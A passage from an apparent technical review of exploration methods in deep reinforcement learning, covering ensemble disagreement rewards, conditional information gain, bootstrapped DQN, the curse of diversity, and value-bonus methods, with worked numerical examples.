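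The statement is much more accurate as a description of the theory available for deep networks. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the values implied by any function of the next state are also linear, so even RegRL's strong form of completeness holds. The eluder dimension is roughly equal to the number of features, and least squares has an exact solution. For a deep network, completeness is hard to check, training may not find the best fit, and the eluder dimension can be exponential in the number of inputs.

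## Does seeking disagreement between models of the environment work?

Neural-E3 searches for a policy on which its models of the environment make different predictions. A simpler approach turns the disagreement into an intrinsic reward, which is a reward that the learner gives itself for informative experience. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then pursue it, with or without a reward from the task. Pathak and colleagues repeat a loop of training their networks to predict the next observation, training a policy to seek disagreement, and following that policy to collect new data. For observation $x_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$, with $N$ models $f_i$ and their average $\bar f$, the reward is

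$$r_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\|f_i(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\bigr\|^2 .$$

The policy maximises the expected sum of $\gamma^t r_t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is below 1 so that later rewards get less weight. When observations are images, the models predict a list of features instead of every pixel.

### The noise problem in curiosity rewards

Earlier curiosity methods rewarded the agent for its prediction errors, which don't fade when outcomes are random, as with the fair coin. To see how fast disagreement fades by comparison, suppose pressing a button produces a random number with variance $\sigma^2$, and the agent has pressed it $n$ times. A model trained on all the outcomes predicts their average. Ensemble members trained on different resamples predict slightly different averages. The two rewards are then

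$$\text{prediction error}=\sigma^2\Bigl(1+\frac1n\Bigr),\qquad \text{disagreement}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, the disagreement is about 0.01 after a hundred presses, but the expected squared error is still 1.01. After 10,000, the disagreement is about 0.0001 and the error is still slightly above 1.

Disagreement can still take a long time to fade. With $\sigma^2=100$, the variance between the members' predictions is still about 0.1 after 1,000 presses, which gives twice the reward of something learnable on which their variance is 0.05.

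Pathak and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a maze with a television that showed a random image whenever the agent changed the channel, agents rewarded for disagreement found the goal more readily than agents rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, both kinds of agent did about equally well. Rewarding disagreement also worked better in Atari games where the agent's previous action sometimes replaced the one it had just chosen.

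The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM, 2017) tries to filter out noise by predicting only features that help identify the agent's own action. It can therefore ignore a flickering light that the agent doesn't control, but not a television that the agent operates with a remote control. Random Network Distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose random parameters never change, and uses the imitation error as the reward. Random images nearly always look unfamiliar, so they keep earning a reward.

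### Planning ahead to disagreement

Disagreement doesn't depend on the next observation, so an agent can use it to plan. But in the main version of Pathak and colleagues' method, the policy trains on rewards from transitions the agent has already made. Once the ensemble has trained on the same transitions, those rewards overstate how novel the transitions are.

Pathak and colleagues also tried adjusting the policy directly to increase the variance in the models' predictions one step ahead. They tested this on a real robot arm with three objects on a table. After 700 interactions, 67 per cent of the arm's actions touched unfamiliar objects, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for an agent rewarded for prediction error. That agent differed in both its reward and its training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from disagreement.

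*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) introduced MAX, which plans routes to states where its models disagree. MAX builds an imaginary environment from its ensemble and picks one model at random to predict each transition. A policy trained in this environment can learn to head for states that the agent has never visited. For discrete states, the reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' predictions, which is a form of mutual information.

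For continuous states each model predicts a Gaussian distribution, and the mutual information requires the entropy of their mixture, which has no exact formula. MAX therefore replaces the ordinary entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy,

$$H_2(p)=-\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx ,$$

which does have one. The result is the Jensen–Rényi divergence. For two predictions with variance 1 and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, it is $\ln 2-\ln(1+e^{-\Delta^2/4})$.

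| Distance between the means | Variance of the means | Jensen–Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.69 |

Once the models' predicted distributions barely overlap, a single observation would show which model is right, so moving them further apart adds almost nothing to the divergence. But the variance between the predictions keeps growing, so one pair of very different predictions can dominate a plan's score.

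Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states where the effects of moving left and right were swapped in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two other methods had tried 40 per cent of them after 60 episodes. However, those methods were designed to earn reward while they learned, whereas MAX only had to explore. When the researchers made one end of the chain random, MAX explored more slowly but still tried every transition.

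A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze provides a cleaner test of planning. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps. By then, a version that used the same divergence but didn't train in the imaginary environment was only about halfway through. MAX's data from Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, produced better models for later tasks than data from methods that didn't plan. Directed exploration mattered for learning to flip, but random actions gave enough data for learning to run.

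MAX needs a lot of computation. In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), MAX outperformed a method that uses a single network to estimate novelty, but only with at least 16 ensemble members. With smaller ensembles, the single-network method did significantly better. A large ensemble may be impractical for a robot whose perception model already fills a graphics processor.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, which reduces this computation and works from images. It trains a world model that compresses images into short lists of numbers, called latent states, and predicts how these states change. Five small networks predict the features of the next image from a latent state and an action, and the variance of their predictions is the reward. The agent trains its exploration policy on imagined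 sequences of latent states, without generating images.

Sekar and colleagues derive the variance as an approximation to the expected information gain. If every member predicts a Gaussian with the same fixed variance, the average entropy of the members is constant. The information gain then depends only on the entropy of their mixture, which grows as their means move apart. The variance also grows as the means move apart but, unlike the information gain, it doesn't level off, as the table for two Gaussians shows.

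| | Pathak and colleagues | MAX | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members predict | Features of the next observation | A distribution over next states | Features of the next image |
| Measure of disagreement | Variance | Jensen–Shannon or Jensen–Rényi divergence | Variance |
| Policy trains on | Transitions the agent has made | Transitions the ensemble imagines | Transitions a separate world model imagines |

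Plan2Explore learned 20 simulated control tasks from images, with three runs for each. The agent explored without any reward, then received a reward function and trained a new policy entirely inside its world model. Overall it did better than ICM, random actions and MAX, all adapted to the same world model. It nearly matched Dreamer, which received the task's reward throughout, and beat Dreamer on a task where a one-legged robot had to hop. In another test, the agent explored for 1,000 episodes, then practised each task for 100 to 150 episodes and became competitive with Dreamer on every task.

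A version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded data did worse, which supports planning ahead. Sekar and colleagues also tested whether exploring without a task helps with several tasks later. Dreamer learned to make Half Cheetah run forwards, but its model was no better than one from random exploration for running backwards or flipping, while Plan2Explore's model worked for all of these tasks.

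### A driving test from 2025

In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) used an ensemble of eight with DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, to explore driving in the CARLA simulator. The agent drove 500,000 steps in one town without task reward. They then tested its exploration policy in a second town without further training. They also trained separate policies for lane following and collision avoidance with 10,000 steps of task reward in the first town. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over four routes.

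| Training reward | Exploration policy, first town | Exploration policy, new town | Lane following, new town | Collision avoidance, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, then task | 75.7 | 73.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| RND, then task | 68.6 | 55.8 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| ICM, then task | 62.6 | 48.6 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| Task only | – | – | 89.0 | 88.4 |

Disagreement gave the best results except in lane following, where RND did slightly better. All the methods used the same world model and the same amount of experience.

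A policy trained only to find novelty could still learn to drive safely, because episodes ended when the car collided or left the road, so safe driving gave the agent more time to collect rewards. In Khanzada and Kwon's formulas, the disagreement reward is never negative, but the ICM and RND rewards are shifted to average about zero. An agent with those rewards gains less from prolonging an episode, which may explain part of its lower success before any task training. The test also used only two towns, simplified images and a car without a brake.

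### Counting the same information twice

All these methods add up disagreement over a route as if each step gave separate information. Suppose a robot has ten steps to learn about some gauges. Each gauge measures a different unknown quantity, which has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and each reading adds noise with variance 1. The robot can read one gauge ten times, or read four gauges once each and spend the other six steps walking between them.

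The first reading of any gauge gives $\tfrac12\ln 2=0.35$ nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A second reading of the same gauge gives $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac32=0.20$ nats, and the tenth gives 0.05. In total, $n$ readings of one gauge give $\tfrac12\ln(1+n)$ nats. Separate gauges give independent information, so their totals add.

| | One gauge, ten readings | Four gauges, one reading each |
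|---|---|---|
| Information actually gained | $\tfrac12\ln 11=1.20$ nats | $2\ln 2=1.39$ nats |
| Sum of gains scored separately | $5\ln 2=3.47$ nats | $2\ln 2=1.39$ nats |

The sum is higher for the less informative route because it scores every reading as if it were the first. Variance has the same problem, with sums of 10 and 4. Shyam and colleagues found this behaviour in MAX, which planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states in the chain instead of visiting many different ones. Retraining after each reading would lower the score for repeating a gauge, but learners usually take many steps before they retrain, to save computation.

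Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct the sum with a reward called Conditional Information Gain. The chain rule for mutual information divides the information from a whole route into steps. With $w$ for the unknown parameters and $D$ for the data so far,

$$I(w;s_{1:T}\mid D)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(w;s_t\mid s_{<t},D).$$

Each term measures what state $s_t$ adds to both the earlier data and the earlier states on the same imagined route. Computing the terms exactly is impossible for deep networks, so CIG compares patterns of disagreement. Let $\delta_i^{(t)}$ be member $i$'s deviation from the average prediction at step $t$. For each pair of steps, CIG computes

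$$K_{jt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i^{(j)}\cdot\delta_i^{(t)} .$$

When $j=t$, this is the ordinary variance. For two different steps it is large if the same members deviate in the same directions at both, which suggests that the steps would resolve the same uncertainty. The reward is

$$r_t=\ln\Bigl(K_{tt}+\sigma^2d-\mathbf k_t^\top\bigl(K_{<t}+\sigma^2d\,I\bigr)^{-1}\mathbf k_t\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf k_t$ contains the values $K_{jt}$ for the earlier steps, $K_{<t}$ is the matrix for those steps, $d$ is the length of each prediction, and $\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the noise. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps already account for.

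In the gauge example, if the ensemble represents the uncertainty exactly, the reward is $\ln(1+1)=0.69$ for a first reading of a gauge, $\ln(1+1-\tfrac12)=0.41$ for a second reading of the same gauge, and $\ln 1=0$ for a step spent walking. The totals are 2.40 for one gauge and 2.77 for four. Both are exactly twice the true information, so CIG chooses the better route.

An ensemble of five can rarely represent the uncertainty exactly. If learning meant only finding out which of the five members was right, one detailed image might identify it and leave nothing to reward at later steps. CIG avoids this by combining the $d$ numbers in each prediction into a single value $K_{jt}$ for each pair of steps. This loses some detail. For example, if one unknown quantity affects only the first number of one prediction and only the second number of another, $K_{jt}$ is zero and CIG treats the two steps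 as unrelated.

Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other rewards on 12 tasks, using the same world model and 15-step imagined routes for each reward. The agents never received the tasks' own rewards. In three kinds of grid maze, they counted how often agents solved the task while exploring. In the other tasks, they measured how many positions or arrangements of objects the agents reached. Five tasks included noise that the agent could trigger, such as floor colours that changed at random.

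CIG had the best average performance, and its chance of outscoring any given rival on a randomly chosen task was at least 0.79. The comparison with Plan2Explore is the most informative because both used the same ensemble. CIG solved a seven-room maze about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. Its lead was also large in a task with three cubes, where many consecutive steps move only the robot's arm. In a scene with few objects to try, Plan2Explore reached full coverage sooner. A method that rewards varied observations solved the hardest maze about twice as often as CIG, but it almost never succeeded after the researchers added noise.

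In the noisy grid mazes, only agents using the two rewards based on ensemble disagreement still solved tasks regularly. Joseph and colleagues describe both rewards as immune to this noise, but when Plan2Explore controlled a four-legged robot, it explored less of a noisy maze than of the original. This may be because disagreement about noise takes time to fade.

In the clean version of that maze, exploration soon stopped improving when CIG lacked the single value for each pair of steps. Without the correction for earlier steps, exploration was slower but continued. Removing the noise estimate as well made no clear difference.

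### Can maximising intrinsic rewards reduce what an agent learns?

CIG corrects how rewards add up along a route, but an intrinsic reward can also favour the wrong kind of experience. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study policies that maximise common intrinsic rewards perfectly, so poor training can't explain any failure.

Their criterion asks whether the data from one policy could stand in for the data from another. A possible world is one way that the environment might respond to actions. For a source of data $E$, a target $T$ and a set of possible worlds $\mathcal Q$, they define the deficiency as

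$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ d_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(G E(Q),T(Q)\bigr).$$

Here $G$ is a rule, possibly randomized, that turns data from $E$ into imitations of data from $T$. The distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. We choose $G$ to minimize this distance in the world where it is largest. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, its data can imitate every finite stretch of the other's data as accurately as we like. It explores strictly better if the reverse is also false.

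Viteri and colleagues apply this criterion to a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine in one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that follow a known rule, which is the same in every possible world. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

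Inspection is strictly better. An agent that inspected can simulate the data of an agent that played by copying the alarm observations and generating random digits and colours from the known rule. An agent that played can't simulate the inspection's answer, because a silent alarm might still ring later. For any waiting time, the agent's data are the same in a world where the alarm rings only after that time and in one where it never rings, so its simulated answer must be wrong with probability at least one half in one of these worlds. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, its deficiency is $(1-s)/2$.

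| Reward | Choice of the best-scoring policies |
|---|---|
| Bonus for rarely seen observations, over 64 steps or more | Never inspect |
| Surprise at observations, with any discount | Never inspect |
| Empowerment, the agent's influence on a later observation | Never inspect |
| Information gain, with any discount | Always inspect |
| Information gain, undiscounted over unlimited time | Indifferent |

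The display keeps producing rare and unpredictable observations that the agent can influence, so the first three rewards favour it even though it reveals nothing unknown. In the last row, every policy gains the same 2 bits on average because, with the prior that Viteri and colleagues use, an agent that only listens eventually becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring.

Rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs can also fail, because a series of small changes can earn more than one large change that conveys more information. Suppose 16 worlds are equally likely. One policy learns at once which world is real, a gain of 4 bits. Another learns 3 bits, one at a time, and never learns the fourth. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities, the first policy earns $15/16+15/16=1.875$. The second earns 1 each time it halves the possibilities, for a total of 3.

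Information gain avoids this error. Viteri and colleagues prove that it always rewards a strict improvement if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, every world has a positive prior probability, and the agent counts its whole undiscounted gain. The same holds for any reward whose total equals the expected increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's final probabilities. The theorem extends to some infinite sets of worlds, but not to the alarm.

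They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds, by summing weighted deficiencies over a list of targets. No algorithm can compute such scores in general. A study of 22 small sets of worlds compared policies that minimised a similar average error over three steps with policies that maximised a reward related to information gain. The error-minimising policies could imitate four-step data more accurately in 18 cases and less accurately in two. An earlier benchmark found no such advantage.

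Viteri and colleagues don't analyse ensemble disagreement, so the failures of the rewards they do analyse don't necessarily apply to it. If the members represented every possible world with the right probability and the agent updated them after each observation, the Jensen–Shannon divergence that MAX uses would equal the expected information gain. An agent with this ideal ensemble would choose inspection under any discount, because all the members would make the same prediction about the display. The theorem would also cover this case if there were finitely many possible worlds.

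Even with an ideal ensemble, variance can favor a less informative action. Suppose one switch reveals an unknown bit as a reading of 0 or 10, and another reveals the same bit and three more, each as 0 or 1. If both values of each bit are equally likely, the first switch gives a variance of 25 and the second a total of 1, although the second is strictly more informative. Practical versions of MAX and Plan2Explore are further from the ideal because they use a few trained networks, look only a limited number of steps ahead, and don't update the ensemble while simulating a sequence of actions.

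### Model errors and irrelevant novelty

A planner picks the route with the highest estimated score, so it tends to pick routes whose scores are overestimated. If 1,000 routes are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 too high on average. Small errors also accumulate over several steps. If each imagined step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a sequence of 15 steps has a 46 per cent chance of being entirely right.

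Exploration can correct some of these errors. If a model wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall to an uncertain room, the agent will try it and record that the wall is solid. Shyam and colleagues argue that MAX reduces errors this way, because the members disagree about parts of the environment that are hard to learn, so the agent collects more data there. But if every member wrongly predicts that a door is locked, the agent has no reason to try the door. In Plan2Explore, even disagreement about the room behind the door may not help, because the separate world model may never simulate the agent reaching the room.

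An agent that has stopped exploring can't correct its model, which is a risk for any agent that trains for a new task entirely inside that model. In the U-shaped maze, none of the methods that Shyam and colleagues tested could use its model to plan for a task, even with larger models and longer training. MAX had explored the maze well, but its model's errors accumulated over the long routes.

Models of the next state also disagree about details that don't affect which action is best. A hospital's models might disagree about how a drug affects the colour of a patient's hair. More data would resolve this disagreement, unlike one caused by noise, but the answer would never change the treatment. AdaCB can ignore such disagreements because its models predict rewards. Predictions of the next state alone don't show that a side effect on the heart matters more than one on hair.

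Learning about everything can be worthwhile when the later tasks are unknown, as the Half Cheetah results showed, but it can delay success on a known task. Suppose completing the task earns a reward of 1, while a 100-step detour earns 0.02 per step for disagreement. If an agent can do only one of these in an episode and doesn't discount later rewards, it will take the detour, which earns 2 in total, until the disagreement there has fallen by half. Lowering the weight on disagreement would end these detours sooner, but it would also weaken the incentive to explore unfamiliar places where the task's reward might be.

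## Do ensembles of value estimates explore well?

Value functions predict only total future reward, so an ensemble of them doesn't model details that don't affect reward, such as a patient's hair colour. But a value function learns largely from other value estimates, so the way it gets its training targets affects whether the ensemble members keep disagreeing.

### Following one member for a whole episode

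DQN shows how this kind of learning works. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

To keep the targets steady, DQN computes them with an older copy of its network, called the target network, and updates that copy only occasionally.

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, turn this into an ensemble method:

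1. Start several value functions with different random parameters.
2. At the beginning of each episode, pick one at random. Until the episode ends, take whichever action it rates highest.
3. Store the experience in a buffer that all the members share, with flags that record which members may train on it.
4. Update each member towards a target computed from its own target network.

This resembles Thompson sampling, except that the learner keeps the same member for a whole episode. Suppose that in the chain of 20 choices, half the members prefer the correct action at every position and the other half prefer the wrong one. A learner that follows one member per episode gets the reward in half of its episodes on average, compared with one in 1,048,576 if it draws a new member at every step.

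Osband and colleagues tested this difference on chains of various lengths, where the best policy was to go right at every step. They compared bootstrapped DQN with other algorithms, including one that drew a new ensemble member at every step and another that acted on the members' combined policy. Only bootstrapped DQN performed well on long chains. For a chain of $N$ states, any strategy without deep exploration needs at least $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to meet their criterion for success. With 22 states that is 2,147 episodes, more than the 2,000 in each run.

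The learner only needs one member that prefers the next untried action. That member's high estimate can then influence its choices at earlier positions. If preferences were random, the chance that none of ten members preferred the next untried action would be 1 in 1,024. The learner doesn't need a member that prefers the correct action at all 20 positions from the start, and the chance of having one among the ten would be about 1 in 105,000.

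### Why each member needs its own targets

The hospital's preparatory operation shows how the estimate for a later action affects the estimate for an earlier one. Half of the members again predict a reward of 0.2 for the new drug, and half predict 0.9. In this example, the drug is the only treatment available after the operation, and future rewards are not discounted.

| | Members that predict 0.2 for the drug | Members that predict 0.9 for the drug |
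|---|---|---|
| Value of operating, with separate targets | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Value of operating, with the average as a shared target | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Value of standard care | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With separate targets, half the members choose to operate, so the hospital soon finds out how well the drug works. With a shared target, every member's estimate of the value of operating becomes 0.55, so they all choose standard care. The members still disagree about the drug, but their disagreement no longer affects the decision to operate, which would let the hospital test it.

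When transitions are deterministic and two ensemble members disagree about the value of a state, they disagree $\gamma$ times as much one step earlier. With $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of 1 shrinks only to 0.82 over 20 steps. The difference can spread slowly, as in the chain, because when every state has a separate estimate, each update of the target network carries the difference back only one step. Neural networks can spread it faster or slower because changing one estimate also changes others.

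### Keeping the members apart

Separate targets can pass disagreement from later states to earlier ones only if the members already disagree somewhere. Osband and colleagues relied on random starting parameters to create this disagreement and found them sufficient in their experiments. They suggest that separate targets may enlarge small initial differences, but warn that random starting parameters won't be enough in every problem. Random prior functions add a source of disagreement that training can't directly erase.

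Ensemble members that share their targets are less likely to stay different. In *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) study two such methods, which use ensembles to correct overestimation rather than to explore. To see how overestimation arises, suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate then averages 0.5, so a target that uses it tends to be too high.

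One of the methods, MaxminDQN, takes the lowest estimate any member gives for each action, then chooses the action for which this estimate is highest. With two independent members, the average in this example falls to −0.125. If the members make identical errors, it stays at 0.5, so adding the second member makes no difference.

In one run of MaxminDQN on the game Catcher, Sheikh and Bölöni found that the two networks' internal representations were most similar when the score was lowest. They compared only four points in that run, so the result doesn't show that similarity caused the low scores. They then rewarded the networks for having unequal parameter norms, using measures that economists apply to income inequality. On three small games, with five runs each, the best versions learned more reliably or reached higher scores. In Pixelcopter, they scored at least twice as high as the other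 methods.

Unequal norms don't guarantee unequal predictions, though. The functions $1\times\max(0,1x)$ and $0.5\times\max(0,2x)$ are identical, but their parameters have norms of 1.41 and 2.06. Such a penalty would reward the difference in norms even though the members would never disagree. The reported scores come from the best of five penalties for each game and method, and they measure the correction of value estimates, not exploration. Sheikh, Phielipp and Bölöni continued this work on ensemble diversity in 2022.

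Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, cite that later work as evidence that value functions converge. In their own tests on two 10-by-10 grids, the variance between five value estimates was only about $10^{-7}$ on one and $10^{-8}$ on the other, so they based their exploration reward on visit counts instead. But their value functions all evaluated the same policy on small grids, so some of this agreement may have been justified.

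Another option is to combine different kinds of members in one ensemble. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses members that each predict the whole distribution of future reward but approximate it in different ways, so they generalise differently. Small ensembles of this kind explored difficult environments better than larger ensembles whose members all used the same approximation.

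### The curse of diversity

On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human performance about 30 per cent faster than DQN on average, although the two methods' best scores were similar. Osband and colleagues used ten members that shared most of their network, so the program ran only about 20 per cent slower than DQN. The amount of data the members shared made little difference in these games, so the researchers trained every member on all of it.

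In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) examined how well individual ensemble members perform. They trained ensembles of ten on 55 Atari games and four simulated MuJoCo robot tasks. On Atari, they compared bootstrapped DQN with a single agent using Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation. On the robot tasks, they compared an ensemble of soft actor-critic (SAC) agents with a single SAC agent. SAC learns both a value function and a policy for continuous actions, such as forces on joints.

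The ensemble as a whole collected as much experience as the single agent, 200 million frames per Atari game or one million steps per robot task. Each member had a network as large as the single agent's and could train on all of the ensemble's data, but had collected only about a tenth of it itself.

Lin and colleagues tested each trained ensemble in two ways. They either let a randomly chosen member control each episode or combined the members, which voted on every action in Atari and averaged their actions in the robot tasks. The individual members did worse than a single agent in most of the Atari games and in three of the four robot tasks. The combined members often did as well as the single agent, and sometimes better.

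Voting can hide weak members, because an ensemble can beat a single agent even when every member is worse than that agent. Suppose a single agent picks the better of two actions 70 per cent of the time, and each of ten members does so only 60 per cent of the time. If the members' errors are independent and ties are broken at random, their majority vote is right 73 per cent of the time.

Voting improved the score in almost every Atari game. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat Double DQN, its individual members did significantly worse than Double DQN. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit in those games came from voting, which is largely separate from exploration. Earlier studies often reported only the combined score, so they could have credited exploration with a gain that voting produced.

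### Learning from other members' experience

The members might do worse because their shared data are poor, or because they struggle to learn from data that others collected. Learning about one way of acting from data produced by another is called off-policy learning. To test the second explanation, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same batches of data. In each pair, an active agent controlled 90 per cent of the training episodes and a passive agent controlled the other 10 per cent.

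This pair is equivalent to an ensemble of ten in which nine members are identical. Double DQN corresponds to ten identical members, and bootstrapped DQN to ten different ones. The passive agent therefore produces the same share of its data as a member of bootstrapped DQN does, but the rest comes from one other policy instead of nine.

The passive agent did much worse than the active one. Across the Atari games, the gap between them was about as large as the gap between Double DQN and the members of bootstrapped DQN, and games with a large gap in one comparison tended to have a large gap in the other. The gap between the passive and active agents shrank when the passive agent controlled more of the episodes. In the robot tasks, this gap was larger than the ensemble members' drop in performance.

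Acting on a mistaken estimate can correct it. Suppose one of ten ensemble members estimates an action's value at 0.8 when its true value is 0.3, and the best alternative is worth 0.6. When that member controls an episode, it takes the action and gets evidence that its estimate is too high. If the other nine members estimate the action's value below 0.6, they avoid it, and their episodes provide no such evidence. The mistaken estimate is therefore tested in only a tenth of the episodes, while a single agent with the same estimate could test it in all of them.

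These results don't show that wider coverage of states and actions is harmful. The active and passive agents trained on the same data, so coverage can't explain the gap between them. In Atari, the members of bootstrapped DQN did better than the passive agent, even though they probably had a harder off-policy problem because their data came from more policies. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the ensemble's wider coverage helped, but leave a rigorous test to future work.

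They tried several remedies, mostly on four Atari games, with the replay buffer also tested on the robot tasks.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep more past experience | Helped with two robots, Humanoid and Walker, but the loss remained for Ant and largely remained in Atari |
| Use fewer members or share more network layers | Individual members improved, but voting helped less |
| Draw at least half of each member's training data from its own episodes | Did not reduce the loss |
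| Switch to a new member at every step | Did not reduce the loss |
| End an episode whenever the player loses a life | The loss remained |
| Predict the distribution of future reward instead of its average | The loss remained |
| Train each member on a random part of the data | Performance fell |

Sampling more of a member's own data adds no new data. If the member made a mistake in only a few episodes, repeating them gives it little evidence about anything else. Making the members more alike brings their data closer to what each would have collected alone, but similar members also make similar mistakes, so a vote corrects fewer of them.

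### Sharing what the members learn

Sharing network layers may also help the ensemble learn features that work for a wider range of behaviour, because the shared layers have to support several value functions at once. Lin and colleagues tried to get this benefit without making the members alike. In Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL), each member keeps its own network but also learns to predict every other member's values.

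With ten members, each network has ten outputs. Member $i$ uses output $i$ to choose its actions, and trains output $j$ to predict the values that member $j$ would learn. For all pairs of members, the update is

$$Q_i^j(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\bar Q_j^j(s',a'_j),$$

where $\bar Q_j^j$ is member $j$'s own target network and $a'_j$ is the action that member $j$ would choose. The extra outputs never choose actions. They only shape the features that the member uses for its own values.

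CERL improved the performance of individual members and of the ensemble as a whole in Atari and the robot tasks. On Humanoid with a small replay buffer, the gap between a single agent and the average member fell from about 3,000 points to about 500. Sharing layers also improved individual Atari members, but voting among them worked no better than voting among separate networks, probably because the members were less diverse.

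The extra outputs increased the Atari networks' parameter count by at most 5 per cent. Adding a similar number of parameters without the extra predictions had almost no effect, so network size doesn't explain the improvement. Two other ways of learning features gave no clear benefit in preliminary tests, which suggests the choice of extra task matters. CERL still needs a separate network for each ensemble member, which may be impractical for very large models.

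### Acting on the mean and the spread

A learner can also use all of its value functions at every step. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the members' average value for an action and $\sigma(s,a)$ is the standard deviation between them, it takes the action with the highest

$$\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a).$$

SUNRISE (Lee, Laskin and colleagues, 2021) explores in this way. With a positive $\beta$, the agent favours actions that the members disagree about, and with a negative $\beta$ it avoids them.

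In the hospital example with separate targets, operating has an average value of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.35. With $\beta=1$ its score is 0.90, so the hospital operates on every patient until new evidence changes the estimates. With $\beta=0.1$ the score is 0.585, below the 0.6 for standard care, so the hospital never operates. A learner that follows one member at a time would operate on about half the patients without choosing $\beta$.

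Using all the members' estimates to choose each action avoids splitting the episodes between ten separate policies. But each member still learns from actions that it might not have chosen. Lin and colleagues leave such methods, including SUNRISE, to future work, so their results don't establish whether the curse of diversity affects them. They did test switching members at every step, but that strategy uses only one member's estimates at a time.

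An agent may not need several value functions to measure the spread of its value estimates. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) use one model of the environment and one value function to make several estimates of the same state's value. The agent can use the value function directly, or imagine one or more steps with the model and add the predicted rewards to the value of the state it reaches. If the model and value function are both correct, all these estimates agree.

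The estimates can also agree when both are wrong. A model that predicts no reward anywhere is consistent with a value function that is zero everywhere, even if an unexplored room contains a large reward. Filos and colleagues found their measure useful for exploration, but they did not set out to show that it was better than an ensemble of separate networks.

### Optimism before the first visit

Intrinsic rewards can encourage an agent to repeat a familiar action instead of trying a new one. Suppose an agent goes left once and gets a novelty reward of 1, which raises its estimate for left. It has never gone right, so its estimate for right is still near zero, and it goes left again. The novelty reward fades only as the agent keeps going left.

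Wahab and colleagues call the missing property first-visit optimism, which means giving an action a high value before the agent has tried it. Their method, Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE), leaves the ordinary value function $q$ unchanged and adds a bonus only when choosing an action:

$$\arg\max_a\Bigl[q(s,a)+c\max_i\bigl|\hat f_i(s,a)-f_i(s,a)\bigr|\Bigr].$$

Each $f_i$ is a random network with fixed parameters, and $\hat f_i$ is a second network that learns to predict its output. The two networks start with independent random parameters, so their outputs usually differ even for actions the agent has never taken. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

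Training $\hat f_i$ directly on the values of $f_i$ would probably make the bonus fade too quickly for deep exploration. VBE instead treats $f_i$ as a value function and trains $\hat f_i$ with the reward

$$r_i=f_i(s,a)-\gamma f_i(s',a').$$

The total discounted reward over $n$ steps is

$$\begin{aligned}
&f_i(s_0,a_0)-\gamma f_i(s_1,a_1)\\
&\quad+\gamma\bigl[f_i(s_1,a_1)-\gamma f_i(s_2,a_2)\bigr]+\cdots\\
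&=f_i(s_0,a_0)-\gamma^n f_i(s_n,a_n).
\end{aligned}$$

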